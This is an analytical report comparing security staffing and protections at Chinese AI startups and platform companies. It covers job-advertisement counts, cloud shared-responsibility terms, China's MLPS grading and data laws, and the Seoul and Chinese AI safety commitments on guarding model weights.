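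Wu and colleagues at the research institute Epoch AI studied more than 1,600 job advertisements from DeepSeek, MiniMax, Moonshot, Zhipu, ByteDance and Alibaba. For ByteDance and Alibaba, they focused on the AI teams, Seed and Qwen. They looked for clues about each company's plans for chips, data centres, products and customers. They did not count security roles, but some of their findings are relevant to security.

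Startups are taking on more of their own infrastructure. DeepSeek advertised a data centre job in Inner Mongolia. Moonshot wanted people to procure cloud computing and data centres, and to coordinate public cloud services with its own computing centres. MiniMax was looking for engineers to help build its data centres. Its annual report, approved two months earlier, had described an "asset-light model" in which it rents computing and avoids owning hardware. Either the company's plans were changing or its "self-built" data centres will still use a good deal of leased equipment.

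A company that moves from a rented cloud to its own data centre takes over security work that its provider used to do, such as controlling who enters the building, keeping the machines' software up to date, separating the networks and disposing of old disks safely. It gains some protection, since no other customer shares its machines and fewer outsiders have access to them. But a startup that had enough security staff while it rented could be badly short of them a year later, even if none had left.

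Chinese companies asked applicants for technical jobs for an average minimum of 1.6 years of experience, while OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind asked for 5.5. Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's chief executive, has said his firm "hires on ability, not experience". The comparison uses 1,258 advertisements from a single snapshot of ten companies' careers sites on 23 June 2026. Wu and colleagues used the lower number when an advertisement gave a range.

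Their average is sensitive to how they treated advertisements that gave no number of years of experience. They counted campus recruitment, which made up nearly a fifth of the open engineering roles at the Chinese companies, as asking for zero years. Their notes are inconsistent about the rest. One implies that they counted every blank as zero, and another that they left out blanks unless the job was for students or new graduates. When they included only advertisements with an explicit figure, the Chinese average rose to 3.4 years and the American one stayed at 5.5, a gap of about two years instead of four.

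Experience matters in security because people who have dealt with a break-in usually recognise the next one sooner. But the averages cover all technical jobs, most of them presumably in research and engineering. They also combine ByteDance and Alibaba with the four startups, so the 1.6-year figure is no evidence that startups hire less experienced people than platform companies do. At most, it suggests that Chinese AI teams in general have fewer veterans who might object to a careless shortcut.

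DeepSeek is harder to classify than Moonshot because it is backed by High-Flyer, a hedge fund that trades by algorithm. Moonshot also has large investors, but investors don't usually manage a company's logins. Wu and colleagues found only one sales job among DeepSeek's 47 advertisements and left the company out of their comparison of commercial strategies, partly because of High-Flyer's backing. That backing also makes DeepSeek's security harder to judge, because a fund like High-Flyer has its own secret code to protect and DeepSeek may have inherited staff, logins or habits from it. If so, they did not prevent DeepSeek from leaving a database open to the internet in January 2025.

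### Counting security roles in job advertisements

Counting security jobs at the six companies would be fairly easy, but it would also be easy to make mistakes. The researcher would save every advertisement on the same day and record the date, because companies add and remove them all the time. A search for *anquan* would find most of the relevant ones, along with many for content reviewers. It would miss jobs whose titles refer to penetration testing, permissions or intrusion detection, so those terms need separate searches.

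The next step is to sort the jobs by their duties. Some advertisements will mix safety and security work, and these are better reported separately than forced into one category. The researcher also has to remove duplicates, since companies often list one job in several cities or advertise it to both graduates and experienced applicants.

Security hiring is hard to compare across companies because ByteDance's and Alibaba's AI teams have little reason to advertise for security staff if the parent company employs them. A count limited to Seed and Qwen might include no security jobs, and readers could wrongly conclude that DeepSeek takes security more seriously because it advertised one. A fair count would include the parent's security department, but it would also include people who protect shops, payments and video apps. It would be best to publish both numbers.

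Even a careful count of job advertisements may reveal little about a company with few openings. If 2% of the jobs DeepSeek fills were in security, and its 47 advertisements were random draws from that mix, the chance that none was a security job would be about 39% (0.98^47). If the share were 5%, the chance would still be about 9%. Finding no security jobs would therefore rule out very little, and finding one would rule out hardly more.

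Job advertisements also don't show how many security staff a company already has. A company may have no openings because its security team is full and stable, or ten because it has just suffered a breach. Repeating the count every few months would help. If a company advertises no security jobs for two years while its total staff doubles, it probably isn't building a security team, though it might be hiring through personal contacts or paying a contractor to do the work.

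### What a small share of a small workforce amounts to

Without a disclosed figure for security staff, outsiders can only estimate the number by assuming different shares of total headcount. Deep News' *Another AI Unicorn Rushes for Hong Kong IPO* (2025), drawing on MiniMax's prospectus, reported that the company had 385 employees in September 2025, with nearly 74% in research and development. That left about 100 people for everything else, including sales, finance, law and administration, though security engineers could be in either group. MiniMax's own figure of 415 employees for December is consistent with the September total.

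If 1% of MiniMax's 385 employees worked in security, it would have about four security staff, and at 5% about 19. The table applies the same shares to the latest headcounts of MiniMax, Tencent and Alibaba. The shares are illustrative assumptions, since none of the three companies publishes its actual share.

| Company | Total staff | Security staff at 1% | Security staff at 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
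| MiniMax, December 2025 | 415 | 4 | 21 |
| Tencent, June 2026 | 115,927 | 1,159 | 5,796 |
| Alibaba, March 2026 | 131,462 | 1,315 | 6,573 |

If 1% of its staff worked in security, Tencent would have nearly three times as many security staff as MiniMax has employees. Even if only 0.1% of Alibaba's staff did, that would be 131 people, and MiniMax would need almost a third of its workforce in security to match them. The platform companies therefore almost certainly have more security staff in total, though nobody outside the companies knows the numbers.

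Alibaba may not have more people protecting AI models than MiniMax does, since perhaps only a small fraction of its security staff work on anything connected with Qwen. If MiniMax had 21 security staff, all of them would be protecting an AI company. Alibaba could have hundreds of times as many and still have fewer who understand how its researchers train a model.

Having four security staff rather than 21 makes more difference to MiniMax than having 1,300 rather than 6,500 does to Alibaba. Keeping one analyst on watch around the clock takes five or six people, so a team of four would have to set up automatic alerts, take turns being on call at night and leave most of the monitoring to a supplier. With 21, MiniMax could run its own watch and still have about 15 people for permissions, code reviews, cloud settings and investigations. A startup with a team size in between would probably do best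 to outsource monitoring and use its own staff for work that requires knowing the company.

Lack of money is unlikely to stop a startup from hiring 21 security staff. MiniMax spent US$84.3 million on staff in 2025, including share awards, or about US$200,000 per full-time employee. At that rate, 21 security staff would cost about US$4.2 million a year. MiniMax had just over US$1 billion in cash and similar assets at the end of 2025, before it received the money from its listing. More plausibly, startups have small security teams because their founders would rather hire another researcher or believe the cloud provider already takes care of security. Good security engineers may also prefer a large company, where they have colleagues to learn from and to share the night shifts.

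The listed companies publish their research spending, but it is a poor substitute for headcount because much of it pays for computing. Zhipu spent RMB1,594.7 million on research and development in the first half of 2025, a large part of it on computing fees, and RMB3.18 billion in the whole year, according to Wallstreetcn's *KNOWLEDGE ATLAS 2025 Revenue Surges 132%* (2026). MiniMax spent US$252.8 million, three times its wage bill, so even if every employee had worked in research, about two thirds of the money would have gone on something other than staff.

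A security budget set as a share of research spending depends on the price of chips. One per cent of MiniMax's research spending would pay for about 12 people at its average cost per employee, whereas 1% of its staff is four. Its research spending rose by a third in 2025, mainly because of cloud fees for training, so a security budget fixed at 1% of that spending would also have risen by a third, even if the company had no more systems or people to protect. Some of those cloud fees also pay for the provider's own security, but are not labelled as security spending.

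Security's share of research spending can also mislead by rising at a platform company that is cutting its security team. Baidu's research costs fell 8% in 2025, so the share would have gone up if Baidu had cut its security team by 5%.

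## What startups get from cloud providers, shareholders and security vendors

In 2025 MiniMax bought US$75.9 million of services from Alibaba Cloud, almost as much as its entire revenue of US$79.0 million, according to MiniMax's *Revision of Annual Caps for Continuing Connected Transactions* (2026). Most of that money presumably paid for computing, but some paid for guards, entry checks and engineers who repair flaws in the cloud's software. MiniMax would need a much larger security staff to do that work itself.

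Cloud providers publish "shared responsibility" terms, under which they protect the infrastructure and the customer protects whatever it runs there. The Australian Cyber Security Centre's *Cloud Shared Responsibility Model* (2025) warns executives that the customer also keeps the risk to its data. If a thief copies a startup's unreleased model from a rented server, the startup bears the loss, even if the provider made the mistake.

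### Who protects each layer

The table follows the terms of Alibaba Cloud and Volcano Engine, ByteDance's cloud arm, for customers who rent servers and run their own software on them.

| Layer | Provider's part | Startup's part |
|---|---|---|
| Buildings | Guards, entry checks, power, cooling | Choosing the provider and location |
| Hardware | Servers, disks, network devices | Nothing routine |
| Virtual machines | Keeping customers apart | Updating the operating system, setting network access rules |
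| Storage and keys | Encryption tools, wiping disks after use | Switching encryption on, deciding who holds the keys |
| Identities | Login system, tools for setting permissions | Opening and closing accounts, limiting what each can do |
| Applications | Optional scans and firewalls | Code, databases, chatbots, training jobs |
| Staff devices | Nothing, unless the startup rents cloud desktops | Laptops and phones |

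The provider does nearly everything in the first two rows. According to Alibaba Cloud's *ECS shared security responsibility model*, which covers its ordinary rented servers, the company requires two forms of identification, such as an identity check and a fingerprint, to enter a server room. It also tracks each storage device by a unique identifier, and staff must securely erase or destroy a device before it leaves the controlled area. This matters to an AI company because a discarded disk from a training cluster could hold a copy of an unreleased model.

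Hardware also contains firmware, the low-level software built into a machine's parts. Volcano Engine's 2025 white paper on generative AI security, *生成式AI安全白皮书*, describes a serious flaw in some servers' management controllers, the small computers that let administrators control a machine remotely. Volcano Engine updated the machines already in use and kept vulnerable firmware versions off new ones. A startup with four security staff probably has nobody who follows such flaws, so firmware maintenance is one of the most useful services it gets when it rents servers.

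Most of a startup's own duties begin with the virtual machine, software that behaves like a separate computer. Several customers' virtual machines can share one physical machine, and Alibaba's engineers have to stop customers from reading each other's data. The engineers can repair the software that keeps customers apart without restarting it, but that doesn't fix a known flaw in an old version of Linux that the startup runs inside its virtual machine.

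AI companies often run jobs through Kubernetes, a system that distributes programs across a cluster of machines. Under Alibaba Cloud's *Shared responsibility model* for its managed Kubernetes service, Alibaba protects the software that controls the cluster, while the customer looks after the configurations, the credentials and the environment in which its programs run. The startup is therefore responsible for finding and fixing overly broad permissions inside the cluster, such as those on the shared storage areas described earlier.

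Responsibility for identities is split in a similar way. Alibaba provides logins with a second factor, but only the startup knows when an engineer has left or an intern no longer needs the training data. Programs also have credentials, usually access keys, which are strings of characters that let software use a cloud account. Volcano Engine lists leaked long-lived keys among the main risks to AI infrastructure, because an attacker who has one can directly access the computing resources and data. An engineer can leak a key by pasting it into public code.

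The customer is responsible for almost all application security. Under these terms, that would include a database left open to the internet, like the one DeepSeek exposed in January 2025. An ordinary server contract doesn't cover staff laptops. Alibaba Cloud also rents out cloud desktops, where the employee's working computer runs in a data centre and the laptop mainly displays it, but the provider and customer share responsibility for those too.

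### Why model developers keep more of the work

A company that only wants a chatbot can rent a finished model and leave much of the model's security to the provider. Volcano Engine, for example, regularly inspects its own Doubao models and checks where their training data came from. A startup that trains its own model usually needs to rent something closer to raw computing power. For customers who rent GPU servers or use its machine-learning platform, Volcano Engine leaves security to them at every stage, from choosing a model to training and deploying it.

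The startup also has to monitor what it runs. Alibaba Cloud's *Security Compliance Practice Overview* makes customers who rent basic infrastructure responsible for "continuous security operations", which include finding and responding to problems after a system goes live. The most valuable part of DeepSeek's or Moonshot's business therefore probably runs on the type of service where the provider does the least security work.

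Providers have begun to help with some of the customer's duties. Alibaba Cloud's *Cloud security community* reports that many customers, especially small and medium-sized ones, have no dedicated security staff and often fail to review their settings. Since 2024 the company has promoted safer default settings and free checks for common mistakes. It also offers users of its ordinary servers a free package of antivirus software, vulnerability fixes and automatic backups, though they have to attach each server to it.

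Alibaba also runs an emergency response centre around the clock. When its systems confirm that someone is abusing a customer's access key, they can temporarily restrict the key and alert the customer by text message or phone call. For a startup with nobody on duty at night, this is a good substitute for some of the work a night shift would do. The service works best against attacks that look similar at every customer, such as password guessing or cryptocurrency mining on hijacked servers. It is much less likely to catch a researcher who uses a valid account to copy model weights to the wrong place.

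Startups can buy more protection from their cloud provider. Alibaba Cloud's *Shared Security Responsibility Model* describes its security products as drawing on years of attack and defence experience at Alibaba Group. MiniMax can therefore pay for some of the expertise that the Qwen team presumably gets as part of Alibaba. It still needs someone to choose the products, connect them to its systems and read the alerts.

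### MiniMax as Alibaba's customer and investment

MiniMax has used Alibaba Cloud since 2022. As MiniMax prepared to list, the two companies signed an agreement that capped its annual purchases for 2026 through 2028. MiniMax had used about 66% of the 2026 cap by the end of June, and in August the companies agreed to raise all three caps.

| Year | Purchases from Alibaba Cloud, US$ million | Original cap | Revised cap |
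|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 3.1 | None | None |
| 2024 | 10.0 | None | None |
| 2025 | 75.9 | None | None |
| 2026 | 75.6 (January to June) | 115 | 300 |
| 2027 | Not yet known | 125 | 400 |
| 2028 | Not yet known | 135 | 500 |

The caps are public because Alibaba is a large shareholder in MiniMax, and Hong Kong's listing rules require extra disclosure when a company trades with such a shareholder. A change of this size also needs the other shareholders' approval. MiniMax's *Proposed Revision of Existing Annual Caps for Continuing Connected Transactions* (2026) announced a meeting on 15 September 2026 to vote on the increase, with Alibaba required to abstain.

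MiniMax may spend much less than the new caps allow. Its reasons for raising them include computing for training models and answering customers' requests, and "increasing investment in cloud security and protection systems". It gives no amount for security, and the caps can't be used to estimate one because MiniMax based them mainly on its expected research and development spending. But the statement suggests that MiniMax intends to buy more protection, and that part of its security budget is in its cloud bill, so a count of security staff would miss that part.

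Alibaba held about 13.7% of MiniMax before the startup listed in Hong Kong. Yicai Global's *Chinese AI Developer MiniMax Launches Hong Kong IPO, Targets Jan. 9 Debut* lists Alibaba among the cornerstone investors, who commit to buying shares before a listing opens to the public. Alibaba's stake had still fallen to 11.36% by August 2026, as MiniMax issued new shares to other investors.

There is little sign that Alibaba's stake gives MiniMax the benefit of Alibaba's own security. MiniMax pays Alibaba Cloud's standard rates, and Alibaba pays MiniMax's standard rates for its services. Alibaba's inspectors check the group's own businesses, which don't include MiniMax because Alibaba owns only about a ninth of its shares. The investment may have made it easier for MiniMax to pay for computing, and someone at Alibaba may give it informal advice, but its formal protection is what any large cloud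 customer can buy.

MiniMax probably uses other cloud providers besides Alibaba Cloud. Its 2025 research and development spending exceeded its entire wage bill and all its payments to Alibaba Cloud combined by at least US$92 million, and cloud computing from other companies is the most likely explanation for most of that difference. Using several providers makes MiniMax less dependent on Alibaba, but the same few engineers then have to learn each provider's permission system, alerts and default settings. An account they forget at even the smallest provider could let an attacker reach the training data.

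### Moonshot, Zhipu and DeepSeek

Moonshot and DeepSeek are private and have no Hong Kong shareholders who must approve their cloud contracts. Wu and colleagues name Alibaba and ByteDance as companies from which Chinese startups can rent computing, but the job advertisements don't show how much the startups rent from foreign clouds. Foreign rentals matter for security because a startup that rents in several countries may have contracts and support teams in different languages, and different rules about who can see its data.

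Zhipu planned to spend part of the proceeds from its 2026 share sale on cloud computing, so it too can rely on a provider for some layers of security. But a large part of its business runs on customers' own machines. A bank that installs a Zhipu model in its own data centre provides the guards, servers and network, while Zhipu is responsible for its software and the logins its engineers use. The bank may well have better physical security than Zhipu, but Zhipu has to trust it with a copy of the model's weights and can't easily check who there has access to them.

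Unlike Alibaba, another shareholder in AI startups, DeepSeek's backer High-Flyer doesn't sell cloud services, so any security it gives DeepSeek is unlikely to appear in a cloud contract.

### When the provider is also a rival

Alibaba develops Qwen while renting servers to MiniMax, whose models compete with it. ByteDance likewise develops Doubao while selling cloud services to competing model developers through Volcano Engine. A startup that trains a model on either company's servers has to trust a competitor with the underlying infrastructure.

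In principle, whoever controls a physical server and the software that runs its virtual machines can read those machines' memory or copy their disks. Providers restrict their employees' access. At Alibaba, maintenance engineers can reach production systems only through a bastion host, with a password and a changing code, and the company keeps a central record of what they do. Volcano Engine promises customers of its GPU servers and machine-learning platform that it won't access their data without permission. Alibaba Cloud points customers to its legal agreements, outside audits and certificates as evidence that its platform is secure.

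Customers can check some of this for themselves. Alibaba Cloud's *What is ActionTrail* describes a service that records the company's own operations on its platform. According to its *Inner-ActionTrail overview*, customers can receive these records in near real time and see when the platform has touched their resources. The records cover eight services, including virtual servers, storage, encryption keys and Kubernetes, but no machine-learning platform. Customers have to request access through a support ticket or their sales manager, and they need someone to read the records. Since Alibaba produces the records, they are more useful for exposing an employee who breaks the rules than for exposing a decision by the company itself.

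Encryption offers stronger protection because it doesn't depend as much on the provider's good behaviour. If only the startup holds the key, someone who copies the disk can't read the data. Customers who use and adapt existing models on Volcano Engine's Ark platform can keep their own keys and withdraw the platform's access at any time. But a computer normally has to decrypt data to work on it, so the weights are exposed in memory while a model is running or training.

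Confidential computing is meant to close that gap. The processor keeps the data in a protected area that the cloud's own software cannot read, and the customer receives a report for checking that the protection is in place. Ark offers this for running models. For customers who rent whole machines, Volcano Engine describes a version based on Intel processors with up to 256 gigabytes of encrypted memory per machine. The weights of the trillion-parameter model in the earlier example would take up about four times as much, and training needs far more memory than that, most of it on GPUs. Volcano Engine also advertises a general form of confidential computing for training, but its details mainly cover running and adapting models. A startup that trains a large model from scratch on rented machines probably still has to rely on the provider's promise.

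Encryption doesn't hide how much computing a customer uses, either. Alibaba can see from its billing records when MiniMax rents thousands more chips and when it gives them back, which may be enough to guess that a new model is coming. Chen Yingjie, an Alibaba executive, also sits on MiniMax's board and presumably sees its board papers. He abstained when the board voted on the new agreements, which kept him from influencing that decision but doesn't limit what he learns at other meetings.

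Alibaba also buys access to MiniMax's models. The August agreements raised the cap on these purchases from US$0.65 million to US$7.5 million for 2026, and to US$33 million for 2028. A competitor can train its own model on the answers of a rival's model, a practice called distillation, without access to the rival's servers. Any other large customer could do this too, so MiniMax could not prevent it by changing cloud provider.

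None of this shows that Alibaba has misused its position. MiniMax's announcement contains no complaint and describes "mutual business trust" between the companies. That is weak evidence, because MiniMax was asking its shareholders to approve a bigger contract with Alibaba, and it might not notice if someone copied its data through the underlying infrastructure. Alibaba's incentives are more reassuring. Misusing its position would risk up to US$300 million of MiniMax's business in 2026, the value of Alibaba's own shares in the company and the trust of its other cloud customers, in return for early access to models whose weights MiniMax often publishes anyway. A dishonest employee at the provider seems a more plausible threat than a plan approved by its management, and the bastion hosts and records are designed for that case.

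### Startups' own data centres

A startup can avoid this dependence by running its own machines. DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax have advertised data centre jobs, including DeepSeek's in Inner Mongolia, which suggests that all three are moving towards running their own machines while still renting from cloud providers. Wu and colleagues think they are following American AI companies.

The advertisements don't show whether any of these centres is already running, or whether the startup would own the building or rent space in it. A landlord can supply the guards, power and cooling, leaving the startup responsible mainly for the machines, but a startup that owns the building has to do everything in the first two rows of the table above. Keeping one guard and one technician on duty at all times would take ten to twelve people, on the earlier estimate of five or six for each post, which is a lot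 for a company with a few hundred employees.

The less visible work may be harder to staff. Someone has to track new flaws in the firmware of servers and network cards, as Volcano Engine does for its customers, and install the fixes without interrupting a training run for long. The servers' management controllers need a separate network, because an attacker who reaches one may be able to control the server from below the operating system. Someone also has to supervise the contractors who replace broken parts and account for every disk they take away.

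Distance makes this harder. About 93% of the job postings with a stated location in Wu and colleagues' data listed Beijing, Hangzhou or Shanghai, so the engineers who understand DeepSeek's systems probably work far from Inner Mongolia. They will need remote access to the machines there, which an attacker could also try to use. Local staff can see the racks but may not know what a normal training job looks like.

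Using both a cloud provider and its own data centre could be the most demanding arrangement for a startup. It has to move data and model weights between the two and keep two permission systems consistent, and credentials stored on one side may give access to the other. Owning the hardware removes the rival provider from the lowest layers, but for a small team I would generally expect the extra work to outweigh that benefit until it has hired people for the new duties.

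### Security vendors

A startup can also hire specialist security companies to test its defences, protect staff laptops, investigate break-ins or watch its systems at night. MiniMax uses outside specialists, though it doesn't name them or describe their work. In a startup's own computing centre, a vendor could install the firewalls and bastion hosts, separate the management network from the one researchers use, and monitor both. This would replace much of what the cloud provider used to do. The vendor would need powerful access to the centre, so the startup would depend on one more company's security.

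Vendors also sell products specifically for AI, but many of these address problems other than the theft of model weights. The Chinese consultancy 数世咨询 surveyed companies that protect business applications built on large models, excluding general security products, and found that customers were buying mainly to comply with the law. Such products suit a bank that wants to stop its chatbot from giving unlawful answers or revealing customer data, but they do much less for a laboratory that wants to stop someone from copying its weights.

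环球网's *乌镇峰会|360胡振泉发布《大模型安全白皮书》,构筑全链路AI安全防护网* (2025) reports a sales pitch by Hu Zhenquan, president of the digital security group at 360, a large Chinese security company. Hu argued that traditional security firms don't understand AI well enough and that model developers lack practice in attack and defence, and he presented 360 as strong in both areas. He had a commercial interest in the claim, but it is plausible, since startups hire mainly for research and engineering. He made it as a general remark, not as a finding about DeepSeek or any other startup.

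### How much of the gap a startup can close

If MiniMax and the Qwen team both train on Alibaba Cloud, the same engineers may protect the buildings, hardware and virtual machines they use. The difference in headcount between the two companies then matters very little at those layers. Renting from a cloud provider can also give a startup a decent defence against common attacks at night without a full night shift of its own.

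Good management of settings and permissions is harder to buy, but it doesn't take many people. At a company of a few hundred employees, a handful of good engineers could probably close unused accounts, replace old access keys and keep databases off the public internet. They need enough time and a founder who will back them when a researcher complains. A cloud provider can warn that an account has too many permissions, but it can't make the startup delay a launch to fix the problem.

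The ability to tell whether a researcher is acting in good faith is the hardest part to buy. Platform companies don't automatically have it either, as the ByteDance intern case suggests, but they can move experienced security engineers from other work to the AI team for a year. A startup with four security staff can't spare one, especially if it is also opening a data centre.

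## Legal requirements and public commitments that apply to both groups

Chinese law sets security requirements for every company that runs computer systems in the country, and the same rules apply to Alibaba and to a firm of 300 people. This limits how far a startup can favor hiring researchers over security engineers. Much of the technical detail comes from the Multi-Level Protection Scheme (MLPS), which grades information systems and sets requirements for each grade.

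### How MLPS grades a system

China's Ministry of Public Security, which oversees the police, runs MLPS, a scheme that long predates the AI startups it now covers. The government's early instructions for it, available in English in DigiChina's *Implementation Opinions Concerning the Information Security Multi-Level Protection System* (2004), date from September 2004. The Cybersecurity Law made it a general legal duty in 2017, and the current technical standard, GB/T 22239-2019, took effect in December 2019.

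MLPS has five levels, based on who would be harmed, and how badly, if a system failed or somebody broke into it. Level I covers systems whose failure would do limited harm to individuals or companies. At Level II, a failure would seriously harm them or do some harm to public order. At Level III, it would seriously harm public order or the public interest, or do some harm to national security. Levels IV and V apply particularly to government and military networks, according to DigiChina's *Translation* of a government statement on cybersecurity authorities.

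The company assesses its own system and proposes a level, according to the consultancy Protiviti. From Level II upwards, outside experts review the proposal and the company files it with the police, who can object.

If a thief copies an AI company's unreleased model, the main victim is the company, and MLPS grades even very serious harm to a company's own interests at Level II. A training cluster that holds the company's most valuable secret could therefore have a lower grade than the company's public chatbot. The police might argue that losing a leading model would harm national security, which would raise the cluster to Level III or higher. None of the eight companies appears to have published the grade of a training cluster.

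### What Level III demands

Open Security Architecture's *GB/T 22239-2019 Multi-Level Protection Scheme 2.0 (Level 3)* lists the ten areas that the Level III standard covers, including the building, the network, the computers, central security management, staff, and the way the company builds and operates the system. For example, a company must require two kinds of identification at login, one based on cryptography, and keep a live backup at another site.

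The staffing rules require a company to have system, audit and security administrators, and at least one security administrator must work full time and hold no other post. The rules do not require more staff as the number of employees or the value of the data grows. The legal minimum for dedicated staff is well below the five or six people needed to keep one analyst on watch around the clock.

A licensed testing body must assess a Level III system at least once a year, and the police supervise every system at Level II or above. According to Alibaba Cloud's *Appendix 2*, security products in Level III systems must come from independent Chinese suppliers that own their technology. This limits a startup's choice of tools, though a cloud provider such as Alibaba can supply many of them.

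### Which systems hold which level

Tencent Cloud gives the most detail of the platform companies. Its cloud for financial firms has completed testing and registration at Level IV. Its public cloud holds Level III, as do the systems it uses for customer service, billing, and operations and maintenance. Zhipu states that its "core systems" hold Level III.

Alibaba Cloud, Baidu and ByteDance's Volcano Engine very probably hold Level III or higher for their main clouds too. Under MLPS, a cloud platform can't host an application graded higher than itself, so a provider without Level III couldn't serve the many banks and public bodies that need it. This reasoning doesn't apply to MiniMax, Moonshot or DeepSeek, which sell models and chatbots rather than cloud hosting, although a chatbot with millions of users could well need Level III itself.

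### What a certificate shows

An MLPS certificate covers a particular system. Tencent Cloud, for example, lists its public cloud and billing system separately, and its list doesn't mention the cluster where Hy is trained. If Hy is trained on the public cloud, it benefits from that platform's Level III controls, but Tencent would still have to grade the systems its researchers run there.

Zhipu's phrase "core systems" is harder to interpret. Its government and state-owned customers would mostly care about the platform that answers their requests and the tools Zhipu uses to support them, so those systems are the most likely to hold the certificate. The phrase could also include training systems, but Zhipu's statement alone isn't enough to conclude that unreleased weights have Level III protection. The scope of its ISO certificates is uncertain for the same reason.

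MLPS covers only computer systems within mainland China, so a cluster in Inner Mongolia needs a grade, but one that a startup rents abroad doesn't.

The police issue a certificate when they accept a company's filing. The testing body writes a separate report on how well the system meets the standard, but companies rarely publish it. A statement that a system "holds Level III" might rest on either document. Even a good report describes the system only at the time of the test, so if an engineer gives a colleague too much access the following week, that may not appear in a report for up to a year.

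Suppose Tencent has 1,000 security staff and Zhipu has ten. Both can meet the Level III requirement for a full-time security administrator, and both can show a tester that logins need a second factor. Tencent's other security staff might search for unknown flaws, rehearse attacks or investigate a suspicious transfer at night, but most of that work doesn't count toward the certificate. A startup can also meet part of the standard with rented security.

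Assessors seem to look beyond paperwork. BestHub's *2026 Level‑3 Security Assessment Exposes 20 Must‑Have Devices* describes companies that failed because they never turned on attack-blocking in the firewalls they bought, or assumed that a cloud provider's certificate covered their own systems. The article reads like a shopping list for security equipment, so its count of 20 devices deserves some caution. Its point about cloud certificates agrees with the shared responsibility terms described earlier.

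### The laws and their penalties

Besides MLPS, three general laws and a set of rules for generative AI require companies to protect their systems or data.

| Rule | In force | Security work it requires | Highest fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity Law | June 2017, amended version from January 2026 | MLPS, a named person responsible for security, defences against intrusion, network logs kept for at least six months | RMB10 million |
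| Data Security Law | September 2021 | Data controls, staff training, monitoring for risks; for "important data", a responsible department and regular risk assessments | RMB10 million |
| Personal Information Protection Law | November 2021 | Encryption or similar measures, access limits, training, plans for leaks, regular audits | RMB50 million or 5% of the previous year's revenue |
| Interim Measures for generative AI services | August 2023 | Mostly lawful training data and content, with some data protection | Refers to the other laws |

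The top fines under the first two laws are for extreme cases, such as disabling critical infrastructure or endangering data that the state considers vital. A company whose poor security leads to a large data leak would more typically be fined between RMB500,000 and RMB2 million, and Alibaba earns RMB2 million in revenue in about a minute. Regulators can also suspend a service, which would hurt a big company or a startup far more than a fine of that size.

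The Personal Information Protection Law allows fines of up to RMB50 million or 5% of annual revenue, so platform companies face much larger potential fines than startups. For Alibaba, 5% of annual revenue would be about RMB51 billion. For MiniMax, 5% of 2025 revenue would be about US$4 million, which is less than the RMB50 million limit. In 2022 the regulator fined the ride-hailing company Didi RMB8.026 billion under this law, the Cybersecurity Law and the Data Security Law, mainly for how it collected and used data rather than for weak defences.

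These laws also impose more duties on companies with more users. A company that handles the personal information of more than a million people must appoint an officer to oversee its protection. If it handles the information of more than 10 million, it must also audit its compliance at least every two years. MiniMax's total user count is far above both thresholds, though many of those users are abroad, where other countries' laws apply. The duties on "important data" could affect Zhipu if it handles sensitive records for energy companies or banks.

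Since November 2025, companies have had to report sufficiently serious cybersecurity incidents to the authorities within four hours. That deadline is hard to meet without someone awake to notice the incident and someone with the authority to report it. The deadline probably gives startups a stronger reason than the MLPS staffing rule does to organise night cover or pay a supplier for it.

China's AI-specific rules add little security work. The 2025 amendment to the Cybersecurity Law introduced a clause on AI but no new legal requirements, according to *AI Safety in China #23* by Concordia AI, a Beijing-based organisation that follows Chinese AI policy. Under the Interim Measures, providers that discover illegal content or misuse must promptly stop it, correct the problem and tell the authorities, according to Future of Life Institute's *Serious Incident Reporting & Government Notifications*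 (2025). This is content work, though the Chinese rules call much of it *anquan*, which can mean either "safety" or "security".

Public chatbots and image generators also have to register with the government, which had registered 302 by the end of 2024. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* reports that the process resembles licensing and tests for content, discrimination and other domestic concerns. Law.asia's *Shape of China's AI regulations and prospects* lists the 2024 *Basic Security Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* among the applicable standards. That document mostly covers training data and model answers, but it also calls for providers to isolate the training environment from the one that serves users, to prevent leaks. It is one of the few Chinese requirements that clearly concern how a company trains its models.

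### The Seoul commitments

Neither MLPS nor the three laws mention model weights. The first pledge by any of the eight companies to protect them came in May 2024, when 16 organisations agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul. The signatories promised to invest in cybersecurity and protection against insiders for "proprietary and unreleased model weights", according to the text in AGORA's archive of AI policy documents, *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). They also promised to assign "sufficient resources" to their safety frameworks, without specifying an amount.

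Zhipu was the only Chinese company among the original 16. MLex (2025) reported that MiniMax joined in February 2025, when the British government added organisations to the list. Of the eight companies, only these two startups have made this promise. Alibaba, Tencent, ByteDance and Baidu have far more money to spend on guarding weights but have not made it.

Platform companies may have had reasons other than a lack of interest for not signing the Seoul commitments. The organisers approached Chinese companies before the summit, according to *DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises* (Singer, 2025). The commitments also require a company to decide in advance when a model would be too dangerous to release, and Singer suggests that such red lines may have looked too restrictive while the Chinese government was trying to encourage AI. A platform company could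 therefore be willing to protect its weights and still refuse to sign.

### The Chinese commitments

In December 2024, a Chinese industry alliance published its own Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments, with 17 initial signatories. All eight companies except Moonshot signed.

| Company | Seoul commitments | Chinese commitments, December 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | No | Yes |
| Tencent | No | Yes |
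| ByteDance | No | Yes, through Volcano Engine |
| Baidu | No | Yes |
| Zhipu | Yes, May 2024 | Yes |
| MiniMax | Yes, February 2025 | Yes, as Shanghai Xiyu |
| Moonshot | No | No |
| DeepSeek | No | Yes |

The English text in AGORA's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments (China AI Industry Alliance)* (2024) calls for each company to appoint a safety and security leader and set up specialised teams. Companies also promise regular penetration tests of their infrastructure, a procedure for responding to incidents, and measures to detect data poisoning, the deliberate corruption of training data. They promise to encrypt operational data and limit access to it to protect business secrets. Model weights would ordinarily count as business secrets, but the text doesn't mention them, so a company could technically keep this promise by protecting only its customers' files.

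Singer judges the Chinese text more comprehensive than the Seoul one on data and infrastructure security. I think he is right about everyday defence, since a company that actually tested its infrastructure and rehearsed its response would be much harder to break into. The Seoul text is more useful against theft by insiders, because it mentions both the insider threat and the asset to be protected.

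The alliance works under the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology, so its pledges carry more weight than an ordinary trade association's. Singer points out that the alliance made an earlier pledge before binding rules on recommendation algorithms and deepfakes came out. Companies may therefore treat the 2024 commitments as advance notice of what regulators will want.

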